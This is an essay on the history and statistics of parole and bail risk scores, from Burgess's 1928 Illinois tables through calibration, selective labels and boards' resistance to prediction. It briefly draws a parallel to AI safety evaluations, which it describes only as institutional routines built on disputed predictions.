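# A century of risk scores in parole and bail, and what it suggests for AI safety evaluations

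## What a risk score is and how one is tested

A risk assessment tool is a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a person, such as age and earlier convictions, into a score or category for the chance of a later event, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. American parole boards, courts and prisons have used such tools, on and off, since the 1920s. Before then, correctional staff relied on their own judgment about who would follow parole conditions, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment*. The first statistical alternative was a table that the sociologist Ernest Burgess built for Illinois from the records of 3,000 parolees.

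Parole is supervised release from prison before the sentence ends. Under an indeterminate sentence, the judge sets a minimum and a maximum, say two years and ten, and a parole board picks the release date in between. The board's guess about a prisoner's future can therefore change the time served by up to eight years. Pretrial release is freedom between arrest and trial, with or without money bail, when the person has not yet been convicted. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) points out that detention at this stage makes it harder to prepare a defence and disrupts family and work, while a mistaken release can lead to serious harm in the community. At sentencing, a score may influence whether a convicted person goes to prison and for how long.

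These decisions call for different predictions, because a bail judge needs to know about the next few months and a parole board about the next few years. In *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin (2026) complains that courts often overlook mismatches between what a tool predicts and what the court must decide. He explains that many tools estimate risk over several years, which is irrelevant to a short detention before trial, and that some count a simple assault as violence where the statute requires something more serious.

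### Judgment and rule

In clinical prediction, a psychologist, parole officer or judge reads the file, perhaps meets the person, and forms an opinion. An official can instead apply a rule that gives the same facts the same weight for everybody, which is called actuarial prediction. Slobogin describes a compromise, structured professional judgment, in which the evaluator must consider a set list of factors (one well-known list has 20) but decides how much each one counts. An actuarial tool also fixes the weights. One such tool assigns points for 12 factors, adds them up, and matches the total to the reoffending rate of past people who scored about the same.

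The scoring rule can be simple. In *Screening for Risk*, Gottfredson and Gottfredson (1979) tried six statistical methods on the same parole records, from adding up points to much more complex techniques, and found no clear advantage for any of them. Most tools in use today are still simple sums or close to it, according to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*. More complex methods probably add little because the usual inputs (age, record, pending charges, employment) are few and contain little hidden structure.

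A judge or board usually sees the score and makes the final decision. They may depart from what the score recommends, which is called an override. Overrides can be useful because no formula can account for a fact that nobody recorded. The objection is that people often use them badly. Slobogin cites research in which evaluators' adjustments made predictions worse, sometimes because the evaluators were speculating and sometimes because they counted a criminal record that the score had already counted.

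### A scale for a hundred people

Imagine a parole board that has released 100 people and followed them for two years. Thirty failed, which here means the police arrested them again. The board's researcher gives each person one point for being under 25, one for an earlier prison term and one for having no job to go to, then counts the failures at each total score.

| Points | People | Failed | Did not fail | Failure rate |
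|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| 1 | 40 | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| 2 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

This is an experience table. It shows what share of people with each score failed in the past, and the board uses that share as the predicted risk for new people with the same score. A new person with two points has a predicted risk of 40%. The bottom line gives the base rate, the share of the whole group who failed, which is 30%.

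The board needs a cut-off to act on the table. Suppose it treats two points or more as high risk. Of the 40 people in that group, 20 fail. The other 20 are false positives, people the board would have kept in prison unnecessarily. Ten of the 60 people with lower scores also fail, and these are false negatives. The board is right about the remaining 70 people, so the researcher can report that the scale is 70% accurate.

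A board that predicted success for everybody, without reading any files, would also be right 70 times in 100. Gottfredson and Gottfredson (1986), in *Accuracy of Prediction Models*, gave the example of a parole system in which 20% fail and a device predicts with 78% accuracy. The device is less accurate than assuming that nobody will fail, which is right 80% of the time. The rarer the event, the harder that assumption is to beat. Slobogin puts the rate of violent reoffending at between 5% and 20%, depending on the group, so predicting that nobody will reoffend violently can be 95% accurate, even though it singles out no one. The toy scale is more useful, because half of its high scorers failed, against one in six of the rest, but accuracy is a poor measure of that difference.

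If the board raises the cut-off so that only a score of three counts as high risk, false positives fall from 20 to two and false negatives rise from ten to 22. Accuracy increases to 76%, but the board now misses most of the people who will fail. The right cut-off depends on how many people it is acceptable to hold to prevent one failure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call that a normative matter, and the board cannot settle it with statistics.

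Researchers therefore like a measure that needs no cut-off, usually the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who failed had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. In the toy table there are 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. The person who failed has the higher score in 1,288 of them and the same score in 524, so the AUC is (1,288 + 262) / 2,100, or about 0.74. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. An AUC of 0.74 is good by the standards of the field. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 people.

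The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. Whether the percentages are right is a separate property called calibration. If a tool is well calibrated, about 30% of people given a 30% risk will fail. Suppose crime falls, and the next 100 people released, with the same spread of scores, fail at rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The AUC drops only to 0.70, but every risk in the table is now double the true one, so a board that trusted the table would keep people in prison based on twice their actual risk. Fazel and colleagues found that only two of 36 validation studies reported calibration, both for the same tool for sexual reoffending. In one of them, which covered 17,455 men, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

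The meaning of a "high risk" label also depends on the base rate. In *The key role of base rates*, Weber, Schnyder and colleagues (2025) examined four widely used tools, each for a different kind of offence, with almost identical median AUCs (0.68 to 0.71). They calculated that, at realistic base rates, 34 to 38 of every 100 people labelled "high risk" for offending in general would reoffend, compared with 3 to 13 of every 100 for sexual offences, which few people repeat. The likelihood of reoffending may therefore differ tenfold between two people with the same label.

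### Testing on new people

So far the toy table has only described the people it was built from, who are called its construction sample. A tool looks better on its construction sample than it will look later. Gottfredson and Gottfredson explain that part of its apparent power comes from patterns that will recur in any similar group and part from peculiarities of this one, and no one can tell the two apart from that sample alone. In the toy table, eight of the ten people with three points failed. If the true failure rate for such people were 60%, chance alone would still produce eight or more failures in ten about one time in six. A researcher who starts with fifty facts and keeps the three that predicted best is also selecting partly for luck.

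The remedy is validation, which means testing the tool on people whose records were not used to build it. Researchers commonly split the records in half, build the tool on one half and test it on the other, called the validation sample. The loss of predictive power between the first half and the second is called shrinkage. However, a tool built on only half the cases is less stable, and Gottfredson and Gottfredson saw no ideal way around this trade-off.

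Even a clean split tests the tool only on people from the same place and the same years. Slobogin notes that the make-up of the population, the crime rate, how readily the police make arrests, and the programmes available outside prison can all change afterwards. Any of these changes can shift the base rate and spoil the tool's calibration, so the tool needs to be retested at later dates, which is called revalidation.

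Results also vary with who does the testing. Fazel and colleagues found that AUCs were higher in small studies and in studies whose authors included the tool's developers. Of the 11 sentencing tools they examined, two had validation studies only from their own developers and two others had no eligible studies. They attribute the shortage of independent studies partly to funding, since government agencies pay for most of this research and many hire developers to evaluate their own tools.

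### Outcomes that nobody sees

Validating a risk score requires knowing who failed, which is impossible for a large share of the people concerned. A prisoner who is denied parole cannot fail on it, and a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. The people with known outcomes are not a random sample, because the decisions under study selected them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem.

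Lenders have the same problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a small-loans company that had repayment records for every loan its officers approved but none for the applicants they refused. The company could therefore check whether a statistical model was right to recommend refusing a loan the officers had approved, but not whether it was right to recommend approving one they had refused.

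In the example of the ten people with three points, the board might have interviewed them all, kept the eight it distrusted in prison, and freed two who had given up drinking and had families waiting. If both did well, the records would show no failures among people with the highest score, and an unwary researcher would conclude that the scale doesn't work. It would probably be wrong to fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that the eight would have behaved like the two, because the board chose those two for reasons that the scale doesn't record. If the board instead followed the score strictly, it would free none of the high scorers, and the predictions with the most serious consequences for people would never be tested.

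Researchers can partly work around not knowing how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one method, which Kleinberg and colleagues used in a 2018 study of bail. When a court assigns cases to judges at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants on average, so the behavior of people released by a lenient judge gives some idea of how those detained by a strict judge would have behaved. Researchers can only make assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains, and check how much the result depends on those assumptions.

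Another problem is that the records show arrests and convictions, while the tool is supposed to predict crimes. The authorities never learn of many crimes. If the police patrol one district twice as heavily as another, its residents will be recorded as failing more often for the same behaviour, and a tool built on those records will score them as riskier. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more trust in studies of missed court dates, which depend much less on where the police are.

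### Three questions to keep apart

A good AUC on new people shows that a tool can predict outcomes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish whether a tool predicts from two other questions that people often confuse with it: whether it predicts better than the officials who would otherwise decide, and whether those officials make better decisions when they receive the score. A tool can predict fairly well and still be no better than an experienced judge. Even a tool that predicts better than the judge won't change decisions if the judge ignores it.

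There is solid, if unspectacular, evidence that tools predict better than chance. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) pooled 31 studies comparing tools with people, with 45,673 judgments in all. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending more accurately, even after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies. In a much-cited 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid, lay people were right about 62% of the time and a commercial tool 65%, but the participants saw only a few strongly predictive facts about each defendant and learned after every answer whether they were right. Slobogin remarks that this in effect turned the humans into algorithms. In a follow-up by Lin and colleagues, people without such feedback did much worse than the statistical model, and they barely beat chance when the case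 descriptions were more realistic and cluttered.

Real judges are harder to compare with the tools because a judge's decision is not a forecast. A judge may imprison a low-risk offender because the crime was grave, and it would be wrong to score that as a failed prediction. Partly for this reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the comparisons with human judgment mixed. The tools do seem to forecast better than people, but it is less certain how much of that advantage remains in a courtroom.

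Whether risk scores improve decisions matters most to a defendant, but researchers studied it last. As late as 2020, Imai, Jiang and colleagues observed in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that the debate had focused on the scores' accuracy and fairness and, with few exceptions, overlooked their effect on judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that this effect has so far been modest at most. They borrow a comparison with drug trials, in which a compound that passes the early safety tests must still beat the existing treatment and then be shown to help patients. Courts and parole boards have often adopted tools after only the equivalent of the early tests.

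AI developers and governments now make similar predictions about machines. An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, and the result helps determine whether the developer releases it and with what safeguards. A model is very unlike a parolee, and much of the statistics above does not apply to it. The two are comparable because in both cases institutions make official routines out of predictions that experts still dispute.

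## Illinois parole boards and the first scoring tables, 1923 to 1978

Illinois was the first state to use scoring tables routinely in parole decisions, and it began doing so when many of its citizens wanted to abolish parole. Crime had been rising, and people suspected that prisoners could buy their way out. In 1926, prisoners armed with scissors killed a deputy warden during an escape, and the police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other prominent officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. The governor appointed a commission of independent experts. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces the first scoring table in official use to that commission. One of its members, Ernest Burgess of the University of Chicago, took up parole prediction only because he had to contribute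 to the commission's report.

The report, published in 1928, proposed reforming parole through a board free of party politics, whose members would have fixed terms and the pay and standing of supreme court judges. It also recommended using prediction and publishing audited parole statistics every year. *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) presented the public case for these reforms to an audience of prison officials. Burgess said the average citizen wondered why the police, the prosecutor and the jury should go to the trouble of convicting a criminal if a board then turned him loose. Chicago newspapers had recently run editorials with titles such as "Sloppy Parole" and "Abolish the Parole Board?" Burgess answered that prisoners released without parole are unsupervised, so parole, properly run, protects the public better than having no parole at all.

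Burgess knew that one dramatic crime by a parolee could outweigh any such argument, and he thought only statistics could answer it. That helps explain why a scoring table appealed in Illinois. A board suspected of selling releases could point to a procedure that treated the same facts the same way for everyone.

### From Hart's proposal to Burgess's points

In 1923 Sam Warner, a professor at the University of Oregon, compared men who had kept their parole from the Massachusetts Reformatory with men who had broken it. He concluded that none of the sixty or so facts on file would help the board choose better. Hornell Hart, a child welfare researcher in Iowa, replied within the year. According to Stevenson and Cox, Hart complained that Warner had run no statistical tests, and showed that several of the differences between the two groups were too large to be due to chance. He claimed that scientific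 use of the same files could cut violations by half. He proposed giving each prisoner a "prognostic score" and telling the board how earlier men with similar scores had turned out. In his example, a man with 21 points belonged to a group of whom 80% had broken parole. Hart did not build the scale, so his claim about halving violations was untested.

*Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes how Burgess built his scoring table. Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons, and sorted the men by 21 factors, including type of offence, nationality and number of associates. For each factor, he compared the violation rate of every subgroup with the rate for all the men. If men with a regular work record, for example, violated parole less often than average, every man with such a record received one point. A man's score was the sum of his points, from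 0 to 21. Burgess then grouped the scores and counted the violators in each group.

The table he published covers 1,000 men. The violation rates below are his, and the numbers of violators follow from them by multiplication.

| Points | Men | Violation rate | Violators | Kept parole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% | 1 | 67 |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% | 3 | 137 |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% | 8 | 83 |
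| 12 | 106 | 15.1% | 16 | 90 |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% | 25 | 85 |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% | 30 | 58 |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% | 126 | 161 |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% | 57 | 28 |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% | 19 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 28.5% | 285 | 715 |

The rates rise with every group from top to bottom. Burgess's 1928 scale could be scored by hand, yet an AUC calculated from these groups is about 0.79, above the range that Fazel and colleagues found for modern sentencing tools. The comparison favors Burgess's scale because he built it using data on these same men.

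Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, a husband and wife at Harvard, were working on the same problem in the same years. Their investigators tried to trace about 500 men who had left the Massachusetts Reformatory in 1921 and 1922, and reported finding 95% of them. The Gluecks reported that 80% had failed, while Burgess's figure for Illinois was 28.5%. Much of the gap must come from the definition of failure, since the Gluecks followed men beyond parole and counted conduct they considered delinquent even when it was not a crime. Their scale used three facts about the offence and the criminal record, two about work habits and one about mental abnormality.

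The Gluecks gave more weight to the factors that predicted better, and objected that Burgess weighted every factor equally. George Vold tested the objection in 1931 on 1,192 cases from Minnesota. He scored the men both ways, and the two methods ranked them in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Schuessler judged that later work weakened this conclusion but did not overturn it, and the federal parole board returned to equal weights in the 1970s. Vold also split his sample randomly in half and found that men with the same score failed at somewhat different rates in each half. The difference could only be due to chance, which was an early warning against trusting a rate from a small group.

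### How many forecasts the table changed

A table that ranks parolees well may still change few forecasts. Suppose a board had to predict success or failure for each of Burgess's 1,000 men. Without the table, it would do best to predict success for everyone, and it would be wrong about the 285 who failed. With the table, it would do best to predict failure for any group in which more than half failed, which means the 110 men with six points or fewer. It would be wrong about the 34 of them who succeeded, and also about the 209 men with higher scores who failed. That makes 243 errors instead of 285, about 15% fewer. The forecasts for the other 890 men would be the same with or without the table.

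Burgess's table was typical in this respect. In 1949 Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan proposed an index of predictive efficiency, the percentage by which a table reduces errors compared with always predicting the more common outcome. They applied it to 22 published tables and found an average reduction of 16%. Schuessler says the figure was low because prisoners were concentrated in the middle scores, where violation rates were close to the average. Few prisoners had a risk near 0% or 100%, because none of the facts on file sharply separated violators from the rest.

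The index is a hard test, and unfair in one way. A board that can release only some of its prisoners gains a good deal from knowing that one group fails at 2% and another at 44%, but this knowledge does not raise the index, because the forecast for both groups is success. Critics of parole were complaining about violators, however, and most of the violators in Burgess's data were in groups where the majority did well. No cut-off would have caught these violators without also holding many men who would not have violated parole.

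Several researchers thought that better information about prisoners would improve predictions more than better statistics would. Ferris Laune argued that people who knew a man intimately would see what his file left out, and in 1934 he asked several inmates for their hunches about 150 fellow prisoners. The raters agreed only moderately, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.62. Nobody could check the hunches at the time because the men were still in prison. By 1950 the outcomes of 110 of them were known, and Ohlin and Richard Lawrence found that the hunches had done slightly worse than Burgess's method, and that neither did much better than making the same prediction for everyone. More refined statistics also helped little. In 1954 Bernard Kirby chose and weighted his items by least squares, a standard method for finding the best-fitting weights, and his table for 455 federal parolees cut errors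 by about 10%.

### The sociologist-actuaries

In 1933 Illinois created permanent posts for parole prediction. Each of its main prisons had a "sociologist-actuary" who interviewed the men coming up for parole, scored them, reported to the board, and collected the outcomes used to build the next table. Stevenson and Cox note that Burgess's doctoral students often held these posts. Several of the students produced scales of their own, while Burgess published only one study that built a scale. His method lasted because of this staff and the steady supply of new graduates to join it. No other state followed Illinois for decades.

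By 1936 three tables were in use. The Joliet table used 1,000 cases in nine groups, with violation rates from 1.5% to 76%. These figures match the 1928 table, so the prison seems to have adopted Burgess's original unchanged. Pontiac, which held promising first offenders, had a table based on 3,000 cases. It was probably the one Clark Tibbitts built in 1931 from a sample of that size at the Illinois Reformatory. Tibbitts had changed the scoring to ignore any subgroup whose violation rate was within five percentage points of the average. Menard's table had 2,772 cases in 18 groups. The rates at both Pontiac and Menard ran from 1% to 99%. These extremes should be treated with caution because, with so many groups, the ones at the ends may have held very few men.

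The actuary told the board that a prisoner belonged to a class of whom, for instance, 30% could be expected to violate parole. The board then had to judge whether this man would be among them, and Burgess warned against using the figure too mechanically. The members also had a psychiatrist's report and an account of the man's prospects for work and a home, and they saw him in person at a hearing. They had to consider public feeling too, especially where a community strongly opposed a release. No rule tied the decision to the score. This probably made the tables easy for the board to accept, but it also left no way to tell how much they changed the board's decisions.

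Parole officers also received the predictions. Burgess described the officer's job as preventing a predicted failure from coming true, which is a sensible use of a forecast but made the forecast harder to test. Illinois counted a man as a failure when officials issued a parole violation warrant against him, and the officers who asked for the warrants knew which men were predicted to fail. They might have watched those men more closely and caught more violations, or helped them more and prevented some, and either response would have changed the number of recorded failures.

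The same small group that built and ran the tables also did much of the testing. John Landesco, who had worked on the 1928 report with Burgess, was a member of the parole board by 1936. Schuessler, who wrote the main review of the field, had once worked at the prison in Joliet. But the group reported unfavorable results as well, and it published its tables and methods in full, which is why anyone can still count the errors in Burgess's table.

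### Race, "social type" and the argument about origins

Some factors in the early tables were matters of record, and others were opinions about the man. Tibbitts's scale included a factor called "social type", with categories such as "hobo", "ne'er do well" and "gangster". An interviewer had to choose the label, so the table relied on the kind of judgment it was supposed to constrain. Nationality was among Burgess's 21 factors, and most of the models he and his colleagues developed included race, according to Gross's *History, Race, and Prediction* (2008). The Gluecks did not include race.

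Stevenson and Cox see in these scales the influence of eugenic criminology, the belief that crime comes mostly from people who are defective from birth. Anyone who held that belief would expect a parole board to separate the "normals", whom a short stay in prison might reform, from the incorrigibles, who should be held for as long as the law allowed, partly so that they would have no children. A score that ranks prisoners suits that task well, and indeterminate sentences allowed the board to act on the ranking. The statistics came from men like Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed many of their methods to study heredity and improve the human stock.

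Their evidence is strongest where it concerns particular people. Hart's father, Hastings Hart, an official of the Russell Sage Foundation, proposed permanent colonies for "feeble-minded" prisoners to stop them from having children. The son believed that criminals, the sick and people of low intelligence had offspring who "dilute and poison the race". The Gluecks called a group of 500 delinquent women a "swarm of defective, diseased, antisocial misfits" and recommended sterilization and prison to prevent them from breeding. They wanted tribunals of psychiatrists and other medical experts with the power to hold dangerous people for life, and they meant their scale to guide those tribunals.

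Illinois actually used Burgess's table, but the argument connecting him to hereditary theories of crime has to be more indirect. Historians usually count him among the opponents of those theories, since the Chicago school of sociology explained crime by poverty, neighbourhood and social change. Bernard Harcourt's history *Against Prediction*, which Gross reviews, traces the tables to a movement to fit punishment to the individual, in which sociologists looked for risk factors to identify which particular men would fail on parole. Stevenson and Cox reply that social and hereditary theories coexisted in the 1920s. They concede that Burgess did not generally endorse the hereditary ones. In their view, he left biology to others because he considered it outside a sociologist's work, but the inputs and vocabulary of his scale still reflected the older hereditary ideas.

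Burgess's 1936 address partly supports both sides. He recommended prediction as a protection against "the habitual and professional criminal", which is the language of sorting. But he also asked for more probation and for prison training that would lead to jobs, and an officer cannot prevent a predicted failure if the score measures an inborn defect. The eugenic account explains why reformers of the time wanted prisoners ranked, but it is less convincing about what Burgess thought the ranking measured. Stevenson and Cox themselves say that such origins do not automatically condemn the tools in use today.

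Gross also raises an objection that does not depend on anyone's view of heredity. Harcourt argues that the problem with racial profiling is the profiling, not race. Gross doubts that the two can be separated, because the people who chose the categories for prediction were also developing theories of race. Burgess wrote about both prediction and race. Illinois eventually dropped race as a factor for statistical reasons. When the prison system revised its scale around 1950, researchers tested the factors and removed 15, including nationality and race, but kept "social type" because it passed the tests.

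### A table goes out of date

Burgess and Tibbitts calculated the rising failure rates in their tables from the same people they had used to build them, so the rates did not prove that either table would work on new people. In 1935, Barkev Sanders tested a table on a new group. He built it from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934, and their failure rates rose regularly from the best scores to the worst. He then scored 2,838 men released in the following six months. Their failure rates moved up and down erratically across the scores, a pattern that may have been due to chance.

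The first results in Illinois showed fewer parole violations than the table predicted. Burgess reported in 1936 that among more than 1,000 men paroled from one institution under the board then in office, violations were 24.4% below the predicted number. At another institution they were 40% below, partly because the board had released more men from the low-risk groups. After a correction for this, the gap was 18.8%. Burgess credited the board's careful selection and better supervision, and perhaps the general improvement in criminal justice. He presented the figures as a sign that the public was safer.

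The shortfall of nearly a fifth could equally mean that the table now overstated the risk, whatever the reason for the change. Burgess said in the same address that the tables had "worked out in practice", citing a study by an assistant actuary, Sam Daykin, that found outcomes close to the predictions for 18 risk groups. It is hard to count both this close agreement and the shortfall as successes of the same method. Illinois had no comparison group of prisoners whom the board considered without scores, so nobody could say how much of the decline the tables had caused.

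Later researchers drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of gap. By then the actuaries had replaced the early tables with a larger one, the 1938 Illinois Experience Table, which scored 9,000 cases on 27 items. In 1948 Michael Hakeem published a comparison of its predictions with what happened to 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. At every score the men violated less often than the table predicted, by about 13% on average, so even a board that had released only the best risks would have expected too many failures. Ohlin, who had worked as a sociologist-actuary, followed 8,013 consecutive parolees from 1936 to 1944 and also found that the table, built on men paroled between 1925 and 1935, was obsolete. This is the first well-documented case of a risk tool going out of date while it was in official use.

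The overall violation rate fell from 44% in the earlier period to 29% in the later one. The decline was fairly even across the scores, so the table still ranked prisoners about as well as before but was no longer calibrated. A board that took its figures at face value would have refused parole to men whose actual risk was acceptable.

Ohlin's remedy was to correct the table every year. Parole in Illinois could last five years, so an actuary who waited for complete outcomes would always be working with old information. But Ohlin noticed that the number of men who failed in the first year was a steady proportion of the number who failed in all five. Suppose half of past violators failed within a year, and 10 of the 100 men with a certain score released last year have already failed. The actuary can then predict 20 failures for that group without waiting another four years. The method gave reasonably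 accurate violation rates when applied to the Illinois records from 1925 to 1944. Schuessler cautions that a corrected table may still be no better at forecasting individual outcomes than the overall rate is.

Ohlin also showed that 12 items predicted as well as Burgess's 21, and the state prison adopted the shorter scale. By the early 1950s, Illinois had a simpler table and a way to keep it current, which was much more upkeep than many later tools received. This was possible because the people who scored the prisoners were also researchers and had the outcomes in their own files.

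Illinois used the tool for decades. In 1978 the state replaced indeterminate sentences for new crimes with fixed terms. Judges now set the length of the sentence, and prisoners earned reductions by rule. The parole board no longer chose release dates for prisoners sentenced under the new law, so it no longer needed to predict how they would behave if released early.

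## Why most parole boards refused the tables, 1930s to 1971

By 1925, 46 of the 48 states had parole laws, so dozens of boards could have copied Burgess's published method. Yet Stevenson and Cox report that Illinois had the only such tables in use until the 1960s, and Harcourt (2003) counts only one other state using statistical prediction in parole decisions as of 1961. Some boards lacked the money to try. California's entire field staff was one parole officer in San Francisco until the 1930s, whereas by 1939 the Illinois board had three sociologists and actuaries, five investigators and about 16 clerks and other assistants. But lack of money can hardly explain thirty years of refusal, and board members gave other reasons.

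Norman Hayner was well placed to collect those reasons. He had a doctorate from the University of Chicago, where Burgess taught, and he sat on Washington State's parole board from 1951 to 1956, later as its chairman. His 1958 article on why boards lagged in using prediction scores and a 1962 review of opinion by Victor Evjen, a federal probation official, report much the same reasons. Board members believed that every case was unique, and they distrusted statistics. They also feared how the press would treat a single failure, and they expected a table to reduce the board's authority.

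### Blame and authority

If a parolee commits a serious crime, people blame the board, but nobody hears about the prisoner who was kept in and would have done well outside. Glaser (1983), in *Towards More Rational Decisions on Criminals*, argued that officials who learn of only one kind of mistake become as cautious as custom and prison space allow.

Burgess had hoped that statistics would protect a board from this kind of criticism, but a table offers little protection in a single case. If a board frees ten men who each have a 10% risk of failing, it should expect one of them to fail, and the newspapers will write about that one. A written score could make the criticism worse if a reporter found that the board had released a man its own table classed as a poor risk.

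Hayner, in *Sentencing by an Administrative Board* (1958), describes the pressure his three-member board faced from outside. One prosecutor had promised a robber a light sentence, and threatened to act on charges against the board when it would not break the law to honour the deal. In the 1956 campaign for governor, the eventual winner attacked the board for giving unequal sentences for the same crime. A risk table would have given him more to attack, since it gives people convicted of the same crime different risk ratings depending on their histories. The board valued one of its members, a former editorial writer, partly for his sense of how the public would react.

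The worry about authority was less respectable. Glaser recalled that judges and board members especially disliked the idea that a clerk with a table, rather than an educated and prestigious official, could decide a criminal's fate. No one could easily overrule a reluctant board, because boards had almost complete discretion over parole, as Dawson (1966) observed in *The Decision to Grant or Deny Parole*. Decades later, judges would resist the use of scores at sentencing.

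### What the tables left out

Board members had better reasons to distrust the statistics than many of them probably knew. The published tables reduced forecasting errors by only about a sixth on average. In *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making* (1974), Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues add that researchers had never tested most of the tables on people outside the samples used to build them. But they thought the main doubt had been whether it was ethical to use probabilities to decide what happens to an individual.

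The tables also estimated only how likely a man was to commit another crime, which was one of several things a board considered. The Massachusetts board that Warner studied in 1923 weighed nine, including this likelihood, the seriousness of the offence, the man's conduct in prison and whether he had a home to go to. Gottfredson and colleagues complain that later research concentrated almost entirely on the likelihood of another crime, and so gave boards little help with the rest of their work.

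Prisoners whose crimes call for the longest punishment, such as murderers, can pose a low risk of violating parole. Hayner cites a follow-up of 8,954 men whom California paroled between 1946 and 1949. By 1953, 49% of them had violated parole, compared with 17.3% of those convicted of homicide. A board that went by risk alone would have released killers before most other prisoners. The public would not have accepted that, and many people would consider it unjust.

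Boards also wanted prisoners to have a reason to behave well. Hayner's board took 19 months off the term of a man convicted of murder who had joined Alcoholics Anonymous in prison and repaired farm machinery for up to 18 hours at a stretch. A score based on his life before prison would have stayed the same whatever he did inside.

The argument that every case is unique is weaker than it looks. Hayner contrasts two young men convicted of robbery. Ray, drunk and short of money for the fuel bill, snatched a woman's purse; he had no record and had worked for a railroad for more than four years. Don had committed six carefully planned armed robberies and had been in and out of institutions since he was 12. The board gave Ray 15 months and Don nine years, and most people would agree that "robbery" is a poor description of either case. But a table counts criminal record and work history, so it already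 included much of what made the two cases look unique. Most of the remaining difference was the gravity of the crimes, which matters more for punishment than for prediction.

### Judgment against formula

The argument that each person is unique assumed that someone who studies a whole person predicts better than a sum of points, and researchers could test that assumption. Peter Lejins (1962), in *Parole Prediction*, called the relative merit of tables and case study the perennial central problem of the field. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl had reviewed between 16 and 20 comparisons of the two methods, depending on how strictly one chose them, covering outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and behavior on parole. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the experts or better.

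Later reviews confirmed the result but did not find a much larger advantage. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The formulas clearly beat the experts in a third to a half of the studies and clearly lost in at most 16%. The experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which matters for parole because most boards relied on a hearing. The 2025 review by Viljoen and colleagues found the same advantage for predictions of crime.

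Studies of parole also found that expert judgment predicted poorly. For decades, psychiatrists and sociologists in Illinois prisons had ended their reports on prisoners with a prognosis. Glaser (1955), in *Testing Correctional Decisions*, reports that only the most favorable category of prognosis consistently predicted who would violate parole, and that simple facts, such as the age at which a man had first left home, predicted better. Carroll and colleagues (1982), in *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making*, followed 838 parolees for a year and found that officials' predictions were virtually unrelated to what happened, while a statistical device did better.

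One reason may be that people give too much weight to interesting details. In an experiment that Glaser described in his 1983 lecture, psychologists predicted students' grades from four facts, such as IQ and school marks. Their predictions got worse when they were also given 18 other kinds of information, including personality tests and letters of recommendation.

The defenders of case study had two good replies, one of which came from Meehl himself. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula. Glaser likewise granted that a case study can take account of a rare fact, or of facts that mean something different together than they do separately. But, as with any override, people see such exceptions too often, and without records nobody can tell how often they are right.

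The psychologist Robert Holt argued in 1958 that many of the comparisons between formulas and clinicians were unfair. Researchers had fitted the formulas to past outcomes, while the clinicians often had to predict something they had never studied, without systematic reports on how accurate their earlier predictions had been. This seems to me the stronger reply for parole, because boards rarely found out whether their predictions were right.

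### Glaser's bookkeeping

Glaser, who had scored prisoners for the Illinois board from 1950 to 1954, wanted to supply those missing reports. He compared corrections to "a business operated without bookkeeping", whose managers may think an operation is profitable when it is losing money. By 1962 he was calling prediction tables accounting devices for judges and parole boards. Officials would still decide by case study, but they would write down their predictions and reasons, and researchers would routinely compare the predictions with the outcomes.

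The table supplies the expected number of failures in such an account. Suppose a board releases 100 men whose scores imply 40 failures, because its members think these men are better risks than their scores suggest. If only 25 fail, the members probably saw something the table left out. If 45 fail, they should reread their written reasons to find out what misled them. The board keeps its authority and learns which of its hunches to trust.

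This method cannot check whether the board was right to refuse someone parole. Glaser answered that personal experience has the same limitation, and that boards were inconsistent enough to release some men of almost every kind. His proposal met most of the sound objections to the tables, but it would not win over a board that did not want its mistakes counted.

### The 1971 workshop

In June 1971, Peter Hoffman and H. M. Goldstein tested how risk scores affected parole officials' decisions. They ran the test at the first national meeting of a project that the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, a private organization, ran with the federal parole board. They randomly divided 43 participants into six groups and gave every group the same cases but varied the attached scores, so any consistent difference between the groups' decisions should have come from the scores.

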